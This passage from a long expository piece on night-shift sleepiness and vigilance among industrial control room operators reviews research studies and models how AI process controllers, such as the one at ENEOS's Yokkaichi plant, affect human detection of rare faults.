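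Night workers also struggle to get that sleep, because the body clock interferes with sleep during the day. In one of Åkerstedt's experiments, people who had stayed up all night went to bed at 11 a.m. and slept for an average of only 274 minutes, about four and a half hours, although they could sleep for as long as they liked. Train drivers in another of his studies slept about three hours less after a night shift than after a day shift. An operator can therefore start her second night already short of sleep. *Associations between number of consecutive night shifts and impairment of neurobehavioral performance* (Magee, Sletten and colleagues, 2016) found that people who had worked more nights in a row had larger attention deficits at both the start and the end of a simulated night shift.

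The supervisors at Buncefield had to notice the stuck gauge between 3 and 6 a.m., when alertness is near its lowest. The timing alone doesn't show that sleepiness caused them to miss it, because a fully alert supervisor could also have missed a reading in a hidden on-screen window.

### How researchers measure sleepiness

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone becomes drowsy with their eyes open, alpha waves (roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second) grow stronger, slower theta waves may also increase, and the eyes begin to roll slowly. A microsleep is a few seconds of sleep, often without the person noticing. Åkerstedt's group gave people a simple visual test at 4 a.m. after a night without sleep. Missed signals coincided with slow eye movements, closing eyelids and a strong rise in alpha waves. The group saw similar changes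 when train drivers failed to respond to signals at night.

The psychomotor vigilance task measures slow responses. The task usually lasts ten minutes, during which a signal appears at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds and the person presses a button as quickly as possible. Researchers count responses that take longer than half a second as lapses, even though a person can respond late without having stopped watching.

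On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate how sleepy they feel from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep and unable to stay awake). In tests on a rural road at night, drivers who rated themselves at 9 had about a 25% chance of crossing a lane marking in the next five minutes. Åkerstedt regards ratings above 7 as dangerous. He found that people's ratings predicted poor driving better than EEG or eye movements did, which is surprising because people judge their own sleep quality badly.

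Sleepiness ratings miss people who have fallen asleep on a quiet shift, and being asked for a rating may make people slightly more alert. Åkerstedt notes that any stimulation raises alertness temporarily, and that in a driving simulator even realistic rumble strips reduced sleepiness for only about five minutes.

### Reactor operators who rated themselves every 20 minutes

Jensen spent nine full shifts in the control room of an American nuclear plant, three each on days, evenings and nights. The crews worked rotating eight-hour shifts, with nights running from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Every 20 minutes he put a form on the desk of each of the three reactor operators. They rated their workload over the previous 20 minutes from 0 (nothing to do) to 12 (overloaded), and their current alertness from 1 to 9, where 5 meant as alert as at the start of the shift. He collected 560 pairs of ratings.

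Nineteen of the alertness ratings were 2 or 3. Jensen judged from what he saw in the room that operators who gave these ratings were struggling to stay awake. All 19 came from night shifts, the first at 3 a.m., and all three night crews gave some. They made up only 3.4% of all the ratings, but nearly a fifth of those from the second half of the night. Seventeen followed 20 minutes in which the operator had rated the workload between 0 and 3.

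Jensen then fitted a straight line to the ratings from each half shift. The slope is the change in alertness that goes with one extra point of workload. A fitted line always passes through the averages, so his figures also imply how busy the operators were:

| Half shift | Pairs of ratings | Average alertness | Implied average workload | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, first half | 88 | 5.94 | 4.3 | −0.16 |
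| Day, second half | 84 | 6.26 | 3.6 | −0.12 |
| Evening, first half | 100 | 5.49 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Evening, second half | 94 | 5.45 | 2.2 | 0.19 |
| Night, first half | 99 | 5.46 | 3.4 | −0.11 |
| Night, second half | 95 | 4.83 | 2.2 | 0.37 |

The relationship between workload and self-rated alertness was strongest in the second half of the night. On the fitted line for that period, an operator with nothing to do would rate her alertness at 4.0, and one with a moderate workload of 4 would rate hers at 5.5, slightly higher than when she arrived. In the first half of the day shift, the slope was reliably negative, so busier operators felt less alert. The slopes for the second half of the day and the first half of the night could be due to chance.

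The count of 17 out of 19 is weaker evidence than it seems. The average workload of 2.2 is close to "light activity", so most periods late at night were probably light, and most low ratings would have followed a light period even if workload made no difference. The slope is better evidence because it uses all 95 pairs, but workload accounts for only about 10% of the variation in those alertness ratings. The pairs also came from only three operators on each of three nights, and the usual significance test treats them as if they were independent.

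Jensen concluded that managers should keep operators busy at night. His results are compatible with this, but they don't prove that activity keeps people alert. Sleepy operators may put off optional work, so low alertness could cause light workload. If there was also less work to do towards dawn, workload and alertness would fall together without either affecting the other. Time of day might also explain the negative relationship between workload and alertness on the day shift. Alertness rose during the first two hours after 7 a.m., and if those hours were also the busiest, people would have reported heavy work while they were still waking up.

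The study also covered only one plant and relied on operators' own ratings. An operator who arrived exhausted and stayed that way would have kept giving a 5. Jensen did not measure detection, so nobody knows whether an operator who gave a 2 would have missed a drifting sensor. The operators might also have been sleepier without a visitor coming to the desk every 20 minutes, which broke up the quiet night much as Jenkins's interruptions broke up his laboratory watches.

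### Asleep in front of the screen

Åkerstedt's group recorded EEG from paper-industry workers during their normal shifts. The workers monitored paper-mill processes on screens and seldom left their seats, much like control room operators. About 20% of them fell asleep on the night shift. Åkerstedt also describes recordings of 25 shift workers in a process industry, five of whom (also 20%) fell asleep on the night shift. The two sets of recordings may come from the same people. Alpha waves grew stronger for a few minutes before the workers dozed off.

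The 20% is the share of workers who slept at all, however briefly. If that rate applied to a control room with three operators who dozed off independently, at least one would fall asleep on about half of all nights. The others could cover for one sleeping colleague. But everyone's body clock reaches its low point at about the same time, so two operators are more likely to doze off together than if they did so independently.

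Operators can perform poorly without falling asleep. Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues tested 60 control room operators at a petrochemical complex in southern Iran (*Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness*, 2016). The men worked seven 12-hour nights, then seven 12-hour days, then had a week off. They reported sleeping about 7.0 hours a day on day shifts and 5.8 on night shifts. On night shifts, their average sleepiness on the Karolinska scale rose from 1.7 at 7 p.m. to 5.2 at 5 a.m., whereas on day shifts it fell from 3.1 to 2.1.

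They also took three short tests before and after a shift. In the memory test, they pressed a button when a digit matched the previous one. In the attention test, they watched 150 rapid stimuli and pressed a key for every 4.

| | Night shift, before | Night shift, after | Day shift, before | Day shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test score | 104.8 | 94.6 | 106.1 | 102.0 |
| Attention test: targets missed | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
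| Attention test: false alarms | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Simple reaction time (milliseconds) | 227.5 | 244.4 | 227.6 | 254.8 |

The day and night shifts differed reliably only in the two kinds of error on the attention test. Simple reactions slowed more over the day shift than over the night shift, so 12 hours at work seem to impair performance at any time of day.

False alarms more than doubled on both shifts while misses hardly changed, whereas in most vigilance experiments false alarms fall during a watch. The men also responded more slowly on the attention test after a night shift, so haste is an unlikely explanation. They may have lost some ability to tell a 4 from other stimuli. However, the test lasted less than two minutes and most people missed nothing, so it could not have detected a vigilance decrement. The men also took it in a quiet room away from their desks, with an experimenter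 present, and people can often concentrate for two minutes even when tired.

Air traffic controllers showed a similar pattern in 2026. For *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, 17 licensed controllers took a three-minute test before a shift, during a break and afterwards. Their responses slowed and lapses accumulated as the shift went on, and their performance became less stable, particularly at night. But they seldom failed to respond altogether. The researchers think the controllers gave up speed to protect their accuracy. Some impairments were already present before the shift when the researchers compared the controllers with 36 young adults who had been awake for 20 hours, which suggests that the controllers had not recovered from earlier shifts. (A difference in age between the groups could account for part of this.)

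Both studies measured how people respond to signals directly in front of them. A sleepy operator who can still press a button within half a second might not bother to open the page that shows the second level gauge.

Night shifts are often longer than day shifts, which makes it harder to tell whether fatigue comes from working at night or from working longer. In *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems*, controllers who manage ship traffic rated their sleepiness on a seven-point scale. Their ratings rose from 1.7 to 4.0 over a night shift, and by 0.4 points or less over morning and evening shifts. But the night shift lasted ten hours and the others seven, and the study included only six night shifts.

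### Eight-hour and 12-hour shifts

Somebody has to be at the desk between 3 and 7 a.m. whatever the schedule. During those hours, a person on an 8-hour shift that starts at 11 p.m. has been at work for four to eight hours, and a person on a 12-hour shift that starts at 7 p.m. has been there for eight to twelve. But 12-hour schedules usually mean fewer nights in a row and more days off to recover. Studies that compare 8-hour and 12-hour shifts therefore compare whole schedules, not just shift lengths.

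Rosa (1991), in *Performance, alertness, and sleep after 3.5 years of 12 h shifts*, followed control room operators at a continuous processing plant that had switched from eight-hour to 12-hour shifts. Fifteen of them took short computer tests on the old schedule, after seven months on the new one, and again after three and a half years. They made more reasoning errors and felt sleepier on 12-hour nights than on eight-hour nights, and were generally at their worst at the end of the longer shift. More than three years of experience did little to change this. Some measures improved, including how quickly operators responded to a simple tone. No comparable group stayed on eight-hour shifts, so something other than the schedule could have altered the scores over such a long period.

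The results were less clear-cut at a natural gas utility. In *Performance and alertness on 8 h and 12 h rotating shifts*, Rosa and Bonnet (1993) tested five control centre workers before a change from eight-hour to 12-hour shifts and again ten months after it. The workers listened for 60 tones over four minutes. On the eight-hour schedule they missed 0.2% on day shifts and 1.2% on nights. On the 12-hour schedule they missed more, but did worse on days (4.6%) than on nights (2.7%). They felt sleepiest on the eight-hour nights, perhaps because they worked seven of those in a row and only two or three of the 12-hour nights. With five people and so few misses, one person's bad day could shift these averages considerably.

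Two Swedish studies found no harm from longer shifts. *Effects of alternating 8- and 12-hour shifts on sleep, sleepiness, physical effort* (1998) covered 31 people at a power plant who worked eight-hour shifts on weekdays and 12-hour shifts at weekends. About half took a reaction-time test and the rest a vigilance task, and neither group did worse on the long shifts. People felt sleepier on the 12-hour nights, but they did less physical work then. Those who exerted themselves equally on 8- and 12-hour nights were equally sleepy on both. This fits Jensen's finding that operators felt less alert after quiet periods late at night. Both findings have the same weakness, since sleepy people may choose to move around less.

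In *Change from an 8-hour shift to a 12-hour shift, attitudes, sleep, sleepiness* (1998), chemical plant operators felt more alert ten months after moving to 12-hour shifts, and their reaction times were no worse. The new schedule may have helped by removing the old schedule's quick changes between shifts, which had greatly increased the operators' fatigue and trouble sleeping.

| Study | People tested on both schedules | Tests on 12-hour shifts | Sleepiness on 12-hour shifts |
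|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 15 control room operators | Mostly worse | Higher on nights |
| Rosa and Bonnet | 5 gas controllers | More missed tones | Lower on nights |
| *Effects of alternating 8- and 12-hour shifts* | 31 power plant workers | No difference | Higher on nights, lower on mornings |
| *Change from an 8-hour shift to a 12-hour shift* | 14 chemical plant operators | Reaction times no worse | Lower overall |

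Evidence from the nuclear industry is just as divided. Rosa and Bonnet cite a 1982 reliability calculation that 12-hour shifts would make an accident affecting the public 70% more likely. *Human reliability and plant operating efficiency*, a 1992 conference summary, reports that two nuclear sites rated their operators' performance as better on 12-hour shifts, and that operators and managers across the industry overwhelmingly liked them. Neither source is strong evidence about missed faults. The calculation depends on its assumptions about human error, and people who value long weekends have a reason to rate the schedule highly. Operators at Rosa's plant wanted to keep the schedule even though they reported feeling more tired.

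The case against 12-hour shifts in general is therefore weak, but there is more reason for caution about the last few hours of a 12-hour night, when operators have been at work a long time and the body clock is at its low point. *Comparison of eight and 12 hour shifts* moderately favours the longer shifts overall, but warns about alertness at certain times of day. Rosa and Bonnet advise managers to schedule critical or hazardous work early in the shift.

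### Sleepiness on top of the vigilance decrement

Sleepiness and the vigilance decrement can both make an operator miss an obvious signal, but they differ in when they appear and what relieves them. The decrement appears within about half an hour at any time of day, and a break can reverse it. Sleepiness can be severe from the first minute of a watch at 5 a.m. A walk or a conversation may mask it for a while, but only sleep removes it, and even a rested operator will feel the low point of the body clock.

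Suppose an operator detects 84% of brief signals when she starts watching and 74% half an hour later. At 5 a.m., microsleeps also make her unaware of the display 10% of the time. If the two effects act independently, she detects 76% at the start and 67% after half an hour. She would do worse if sleepiness also made her attention fade faster.

Some evidence suggests that tiredness from work and the time of day interact. In Rosa and Bonnet's statistical model, the body clock's rise during the day offset some of the effect of hours worked, while its fall at night made the effect worse. The model predicted the slowest reactions at the end of a 12-hour night. Åkerstedt found that long drives on French motorways added a point or two to drivers' sleepiness ratings, even after allowing for the time of night and how long they had been awake. These results concern reaction times and sleepiness ratings,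 so they don't establish how many more plant faults a sleepy operator would miss.

An operator can miss a brief pressure spike during a ten-second microsleep, but a fault that lasts all night is still there to be noticed when she wakes. If the sensor on the solvent vessel starts to drift at 11 p.m., the gap between the two gauges will be easier to see at 5 a.m. than earlier in the shift, but she may be too sleepy to open the second gauge's page. Her replacement opens it at 7 a.m. as part of the morning routine and finds an eight-point gap.

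## Detecting rare faults when an AI controller handles the routine

Operators at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, day and night. An AI controller now moves those valves. This spares the operators a repetitive chore, but that chore also made them look at the column about 48 times in a 12-hour shift.

### A controller that has run for four years

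The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control loops could not keep the column's level steady while making full use of waste heat, so experienced staff set the two valves by judgement. ENEOS and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, instead set the valves with a controller that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score highly. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Yokogawa-sponsored article, describes how they introduced the controller.

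Engineers first trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. In January and February 2022 it moved the valves itself for 35 days, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. The company says that the controller has now been in routine use for more than four years without a problem caused by the model, and that the column needs about 40% less steam than under manual control. The plant kept its alarms and interlocks, and operators can switch the AI off.

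The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The operators are now comfortable with it, and the staff put its reliability at 100%. Four years without a problem don't quite establish that, since a controller that caused one every 16 months on average would have a 5% chance of the same record.

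Other plants have followed, including the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated controllers of the same type directly run the unit that removes acid gases (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). Engineers introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing safety functions (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*). Cook (2025) reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and that operators intervene less.

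Those controllers make routine adjustments. Honeywell (2026) has demonstrated a broader platform, Experion Cognition, at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Its AI agents deal with abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026 and expects it to widen each operator's responsibilities.

Direct control by AI is still unusual. Rob McGreevy, product chief at the industrial software company AVEVA, expects AI to work mostly as an adviser for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, highly repetitive tasks. Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes is a good example. McGreevy gave this view in MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which AVEVA sponsored.

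### Tools that only advise

TenneT, which runs high-voltage networks in the Netherlands and Germany, uses an AI tool called GridOptions to find lines that may become overloaded within the next 24 hours and suggest ways to relieve them. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the tool offers several plans and shows the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operator chooses one and carries it out. Many plans change how lines connect at substations. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple changes of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%.

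Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from AI that assists a human in full control to AI that takes control under human direction. GridOptions is of the first kind, and they want stronger evidence of its reliability before anyone gives AI more control. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, criticise such tools for giving only "one-way assistance" and want operator and software to work out a solution together.

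Chemical plants and reactors have advisory tools too. In March 2026, Honeywell launched one that forecasts alarms, as ERP Today reports in *Honeywell Pushes Industrial AI into Control Rooms and OT Cybersecurity*. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant for nuclear control rooms that requires human approval when the calculated risk is too high. They tested it on a simulator.

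One-way advice has an advantage for detecting faults, because operators have to look at the network to choose between plans. They may follow bad advice or look less between suggestions, but they still return to the display to do the work. The same was true at Yokkaichi during the six months when operators typed in the settings.

### What the operator no longer does

An operator about to move a valve reads the level first and checks afterwards that the level responded. When a controller moves the valve instead, nothing prompts the operator to make either check. ENEOS has not published how often its operators now look at the column, so the size of the change is unknown.

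Operators may use the time the AI controller saves them to check the rest of the plant, as one driver did with the other gauges in the train simulator. But a company may prefer to give each operator more equipment to watch, as Honeywell anticipates in its announcement.

An AI controller also handles disturbances that used to need an operator. The problems left for operators are mostly unusual ones, such as a failed sensor, a valve that doesn't move as commanded, or conditions unlike anything in the controller's training. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, so we might expect operators to miss more of these problems.

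Taking away the common disturbances may do little extra harm to the detection of faults that were always rare. A drifting sensor was just as rare when operators moved the valves by hand, and the students in Chan and Chan's study missed rare targets more often even when another kind of target kept appearing. Rarity should more strongly affect the detection of problems that operators used to see every week and now see once a year.

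Lost skill may matter more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from office work and programming, but the concern also applies to a plant. ENEOS staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. In 2022, the people who would have done so had been setting those valves for years. An operator who joined in 2024 may never have set them during a fault, and may not know how the column behaves in one.

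Honeywell, by contrast, claims that its agents let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. This could be true in situations the agents can handle, but in others the operator has to work without their help.

### Faults that the controller hides

Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can camouflage a failure applies to any controller that is good at its job. Take an invented reactor that a cooler keeps at 80°C. The cooling valve is normally half open. The cooler starts to clog and loses two percentage points of its original effectiveness every hour. If the heat it removes is proportional to its effectiveness times the valve opening, the controller has to open the valve to:

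valve opening after t hours = 50% ÷ (1 − 0.02t)

| Hours since clogging began | Cooler's effectiveness | Valve opening | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 80°C |
| 10 | 80% | 62.5% | 80°C |
| 20 | 60% | 83% | 80°C |
| 25 | 50% | 100% | 80°C, about to rise |

With the valve fixed at half open, the temperature would start to rise within the first hour. By opening the valve further, the controller holds the temperature steady for 25 hours, which gives the crew a whole day to find the fault. But they can't tell from the temperature that there is a fault to look for. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't compensate any further and the temperature climbs.

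A simple control loop would hide the fault in the same way, but it moves one valve in response to one reading, so an operator who sees that valve creeping open knows that something has changed. The controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves together to serve several goals, and staff say it sometimes moves them in ways that no human would think of. An odd pair of valve positions could mean that a heat exchanger is clogging or that the software is running the column more cheaply. One would expect this risk from the way such a controller works, but there is no public evidence that it has ever hidden a fault at Yokkaichi.

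Better control also makes the controlled reading less informative. The AI keeps the column's level within about 5% of its target, and staff hope to narrow this to 2%. On a well-controlled column, a nearly flat line is the goal, but a stuck gauge also produces one. At Buncefield, by contrast, the flat level line was a sign of trouble because the tank was filling.

A sensor fault can go unnoticed while the controller acts on the false reading. On the invented solvent vessel, the controller raised the true level in response to the drifting sensor. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Honeywell's platform can automatically replace a drifted sensor's value with a calculated one, which would have kept the solvent at the right level. Because the calculated value looks plausible, the screen needs to show clearly that it is an estimate. Otherwise the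 crew could keep relying on it long after the conditions that made it accurate have changed.

### Putting the mechanisms together

To detect a fault that no alarm reports, an operator has to be awake, look at the right reading while the fault is visible, recognise what she sees and report it. A simple model multiplies the chances:

P(detect) = P(awake) × (1 − e^(−λT)) × P(recognise and report)

Here λ is the average number of looks per hour and T is the number of hours the fault is visible. The middle term is the chance of at least one look in that time. We can derive it by splitting T into n short slices. If looks come at random, the chance of no look in a given slice is about 1 − λT/n, so the chance of no look during T is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. This approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get shorter.

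Suppose a fault is visible for 30 minutes. An operator who looks once every 15 minutes on average has an 86% chance of looking in time. At one look every two hours, her chance is 22%. The result depends heavily on how long the fault lasts:

| Fault visible for | One look per 15 minutes | One look per hour | One look per 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 39% | 22% |
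| 2.5 hours | over 99% | 92% | 71% |
| 6 hours | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

Looks at regular intervals would do a little better. One exactly every 15 minutes would always fall within the 30 minutes, and one exactly every two hours would do so 25% of the time. (How often she should look is a separate question, which depends on the cost of a look and the harm a fault does.)

Whether an operator notices the clogged cooler in time depends on which reading she checks. If the cooler's temperature alarm has failed and the crew has half an hour between the first rise in temperature and serious damage, an operator who checks the temperature every two hours on average has a 22% chance of seeing the rise in time. But the valve is at least 62.5% open for the last 15 hours before the temperature starts to rise. If she checks the valve equally often, she is almost certain to see it in an unusual position,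 though she still has to recognise that it is unusual.

Nobody has measured the other two terms for operators working with an AI controller, so the following values are assumptions to show how the model behaves. In this example, an operator with manual valves is awake 95% of the time, looks every 15 minutes on average, and recognises and reports 80% of the faults she looks at. With an AI controller, she is awake 90% of the time, looks every two hours on average, and recognises and reports 60%.

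| What changes | Detected, fault visible for 30 minutes | Detected, fault visible for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (manual valves) | 66% | 76% |
| Only wakefulness | 62% | 72% |
| Only recognition and reporting | 49% | 57% |
| Only the number of looks | 17% | 72% |
| All three (AI controller) | 12% | 51% |

The drop in detection of the short fault comes almost entirely from operators looking less often. For the six-hour fault, recognition matters most, because even an operator who seldom looks will probably look at least once in that time.

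The model underestimates how often operators detect long faults, because it gives the operator one chance to recognise the fault however many times she looks. If every look gave her a fresh chance, the six-hour figures would be 95% with manual valves and 75% with the AI controller. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, because someone who has dismissed a mismatch between two gauges is likely to dismiss it again an hour later. Treating sleep as a single yes or no causes a similar error, since someone who dozes for ten minutes can still catch a fault that lasts until morning.

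### Why the terms are not independent

The formula is exact only if the chance of looking is measured in people who are awake, and the chance of recognising the fault is measured in people who are awake and have looked. Multiplying a first term from a sleep study, a second from daytime eye tracking and a third from a laboratory test could give a badly wrong answer.

Sleepiness affects whether an operator is awake, whether she looks in time and whether she recognises the fault. Even while awake, a drowsy operator opens fewer pages and takes longer to understand them. Suppose that on half of all nights she has a 40% chance of looking in time and a 90% chance of recognising the fault, while on the other half her chances are 4% and 30%. The averages are 22% and 60%, so a model that multiplies them gives a detection rate of 13%. Her actual rate, leaving out any time she is asleep, is 19%. The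 model's single figure is too low overall, and it also doesn't show that on bad nights she detects only about one fault in 80.

Taking away the valve work could also change more than one term at once, because it removes looks and makes nights quieter. Jensen's reactor operators rated themselves less alert after light work late at night, although he could not show that the light work was the cause. Fewer looks also give the operator less experience of normal conditions, which should make unusual ones harder to recognise. If the controller also hides the early signs, T shrinks along with λ, and an estimate that changes only the number of looks will be too optimistic.

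The dependence can also help the operator. A colleague who mentions that the cooling valve seems rather far open prompts her to look, tells her what to look for, and probably makes her a little more alert.

### Experiments with AI that is sometimes wrong

No well-known study has measured how many faults operators detect over long shifts beside an AI controller. ENEOS and Yokogawa have published figures on steam, product quality and running time, but not on what the operators noticed or missed. The closest experiments come from programming and nursing, and they mostly concern the last term of the model, because participants were given something to judge and did not have to remember to look.

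Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and the participant had to run a set of automatic tests before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the tests fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the tests. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

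A silent defect is a fair stand-in for a plant fault that sets off no alarm. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 tasks, but their checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, much like an operator who opens the second gauge's page and looks only for something flashing red.

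Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. Skill in Python helped, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This somewhat supports the worry about skill, since knowledge of the underlying work let people recognise errors.

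The most striking result involved task order. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A failure seems to have made people careful until a single success made them relax.

The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed 39%. If their extra care had merely worn off, they should have returned to about that rate instead of dropping to 9%, which is another reason for caution. Task difficulty also varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference, but 9% is probably too low.

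Even if the true effect is half as large, it would still be a problem for a plant. These participants saw an obvious failure in every third task, whereas an operator whose controller has run for four years without trouble has had no comparable warning to stay alert.

After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been correct, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

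Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested AI that advises on patients. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten cases. They used vital signs and laboratory results to rate how concerned they were about each patient. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

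*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when its predictions were most accurate. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of 100% means that they could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger fall means that they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies. For example, if a nurse rated emergencies three points higher than other cases without AI, a fall of 120% would leave her rating them 0.6 points lower.

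Nurses without AI handled some of these cases easily. The evidence was still on the screen, and the AI's notes sometimes contradicted its prediction, but the prediction outweighed everything else. The researchers believe the prediction changed how people read the data. They do not think participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the software.

In a control room, the experiment is most relevant to software that ranks or filters alarms. The researchers imagine a reactor in which such a system labels a slow fall in coolant pressure as harmless. The experiment suggests that an operator who saw that label might look at the falling pressure and agree. It is less relevant to a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which does not assess whether the column is healthy, although a steady level may have a similar effect.

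### What AI prevents and what it can find

An AI controller may also prevent some faults. In the table of assumed values, the share of 30-minute faults that the operator misses rises from 34% to 88%. The plant would still have fewer missed faults in total if the controller prevented more than 61% of the faults that need a person. This might be possible for some kinds of fault, because a controller never gets tired or mistypes a setting. Yokogawa (2023) says that ending manual inputs at Yokkaichi helped to prevent human error and reduced operators' stress. Better valve control seems less likely to prevent faults such as a sticking gauge.

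The companies' claims for larger systems are bigger and less certain. Indian Chemical News' *Borouge rolls out industry first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* (2026) reports potential gains of up to 20% in efficiency and a 20% reduction in downtime. These are estimates from a proof of concept, and downtime does not measure how many faults people missed.

AI can also help detect faults. One of Honeywell's agents looks for sensors that have frozen or are drifting while their readings stay within normal limits, so that no standard alarm sounds. Faults of this kind occurred at Buncefield and on the solvent vessel. Software can compare every gauge on a site with its neighbours all night, a task that would bore a human operator. ADNOC Gas, in Abu Dhabi, tried the agent in late 2025. Honeywell also says that in several pilots its software predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average.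 Its announcement doesn't include the rate of false predictions, which an operator would need to decide how seriously to take one.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 sensors and each drifts once in five years, which makes about four drifts a week. If the software catches 80% of them and raises one false warning per sensor every 1,000 days, the operator would get about three real warnings and seven false ones a week. That is a much better ratio than in the 1983 study where 7% of alarms led to any action, and ten warnings a week is manageable.

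Hospitals provide some evidence that this kind of help works in practice. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients at a hospital that used an AI model to identify those getting worse. The intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The study was observational, but it covered real wards, where staff could examine the patient and talk to one another. The Ohio State participants had only a screen, and the researchers deliberately included cases in which the AI was badly wrong. The two results can both be right, because an alert that is usually correct may help patients on average and still mislead staff when it fails.

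If software catches 80% of faults and the operator independently catches 12%, together they catch about 82%, provided she acts on the software's warnings. That is better than the 66% she caught with manual valves, but almost all of it comes from the software. She adds to the total only by catching faults that the software misses, and those are likely to be the hardest to catch. She may well miss them too, in which case the total stays close to 80%. The fault-detection software and the control software are also likely to fail together if they rely on the same sensors or the same model of the plant.

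## Measures that restore detection, and their costs

Even good fault-detection software leaves some faults for the operator to find. The measures that would help her depend on why she misses faults. Most measures have drawbacks, such as extra staff, needless calls or less efficient control, and most of the evidence comes from outside control rooms.

### Breaks and rotation

Rest is the best-tested remedy for the vigilance decrement, and it worked for both Mackworth's observers and the trainees at Fort Bliss. If a plant followed the Fort Bliss schedule throughout a shift, each person would watch for 30 minutes in every 40. The plant would need four people to fill three positions, a third more staff than without breaks.

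Two operators can rotate every half hour between watching the screens and other work, but this means 23 handovers in a 12-hour shift. The person taking over may not know, for example, that a valve now 60% open was 50% open at midnight. The outgoing operator can reduce this risk by reading out the important values and saying how they have changed, which also makes both operators look at them.

Experienced staff may not need such frequent breaks, judging by the airport screeners and breast-screening specialists. An operator who can't leave her desk could still have brief interruptions like those in Jenkins's experiment, which have almost no drawbacks.

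### Test faults with feedback

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then display a message that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often and learn about their misses, which they would otherwise seldom hear about.

Laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection of the rare targets rose only when people had bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer periods of rare targets without it. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, gives the schedule as 40 searches before each block of 200. False alarms also rose,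 so the bursts probably made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one. Another group of researchers raised both detection and false alarms by falsely telling people that they had missed targets.

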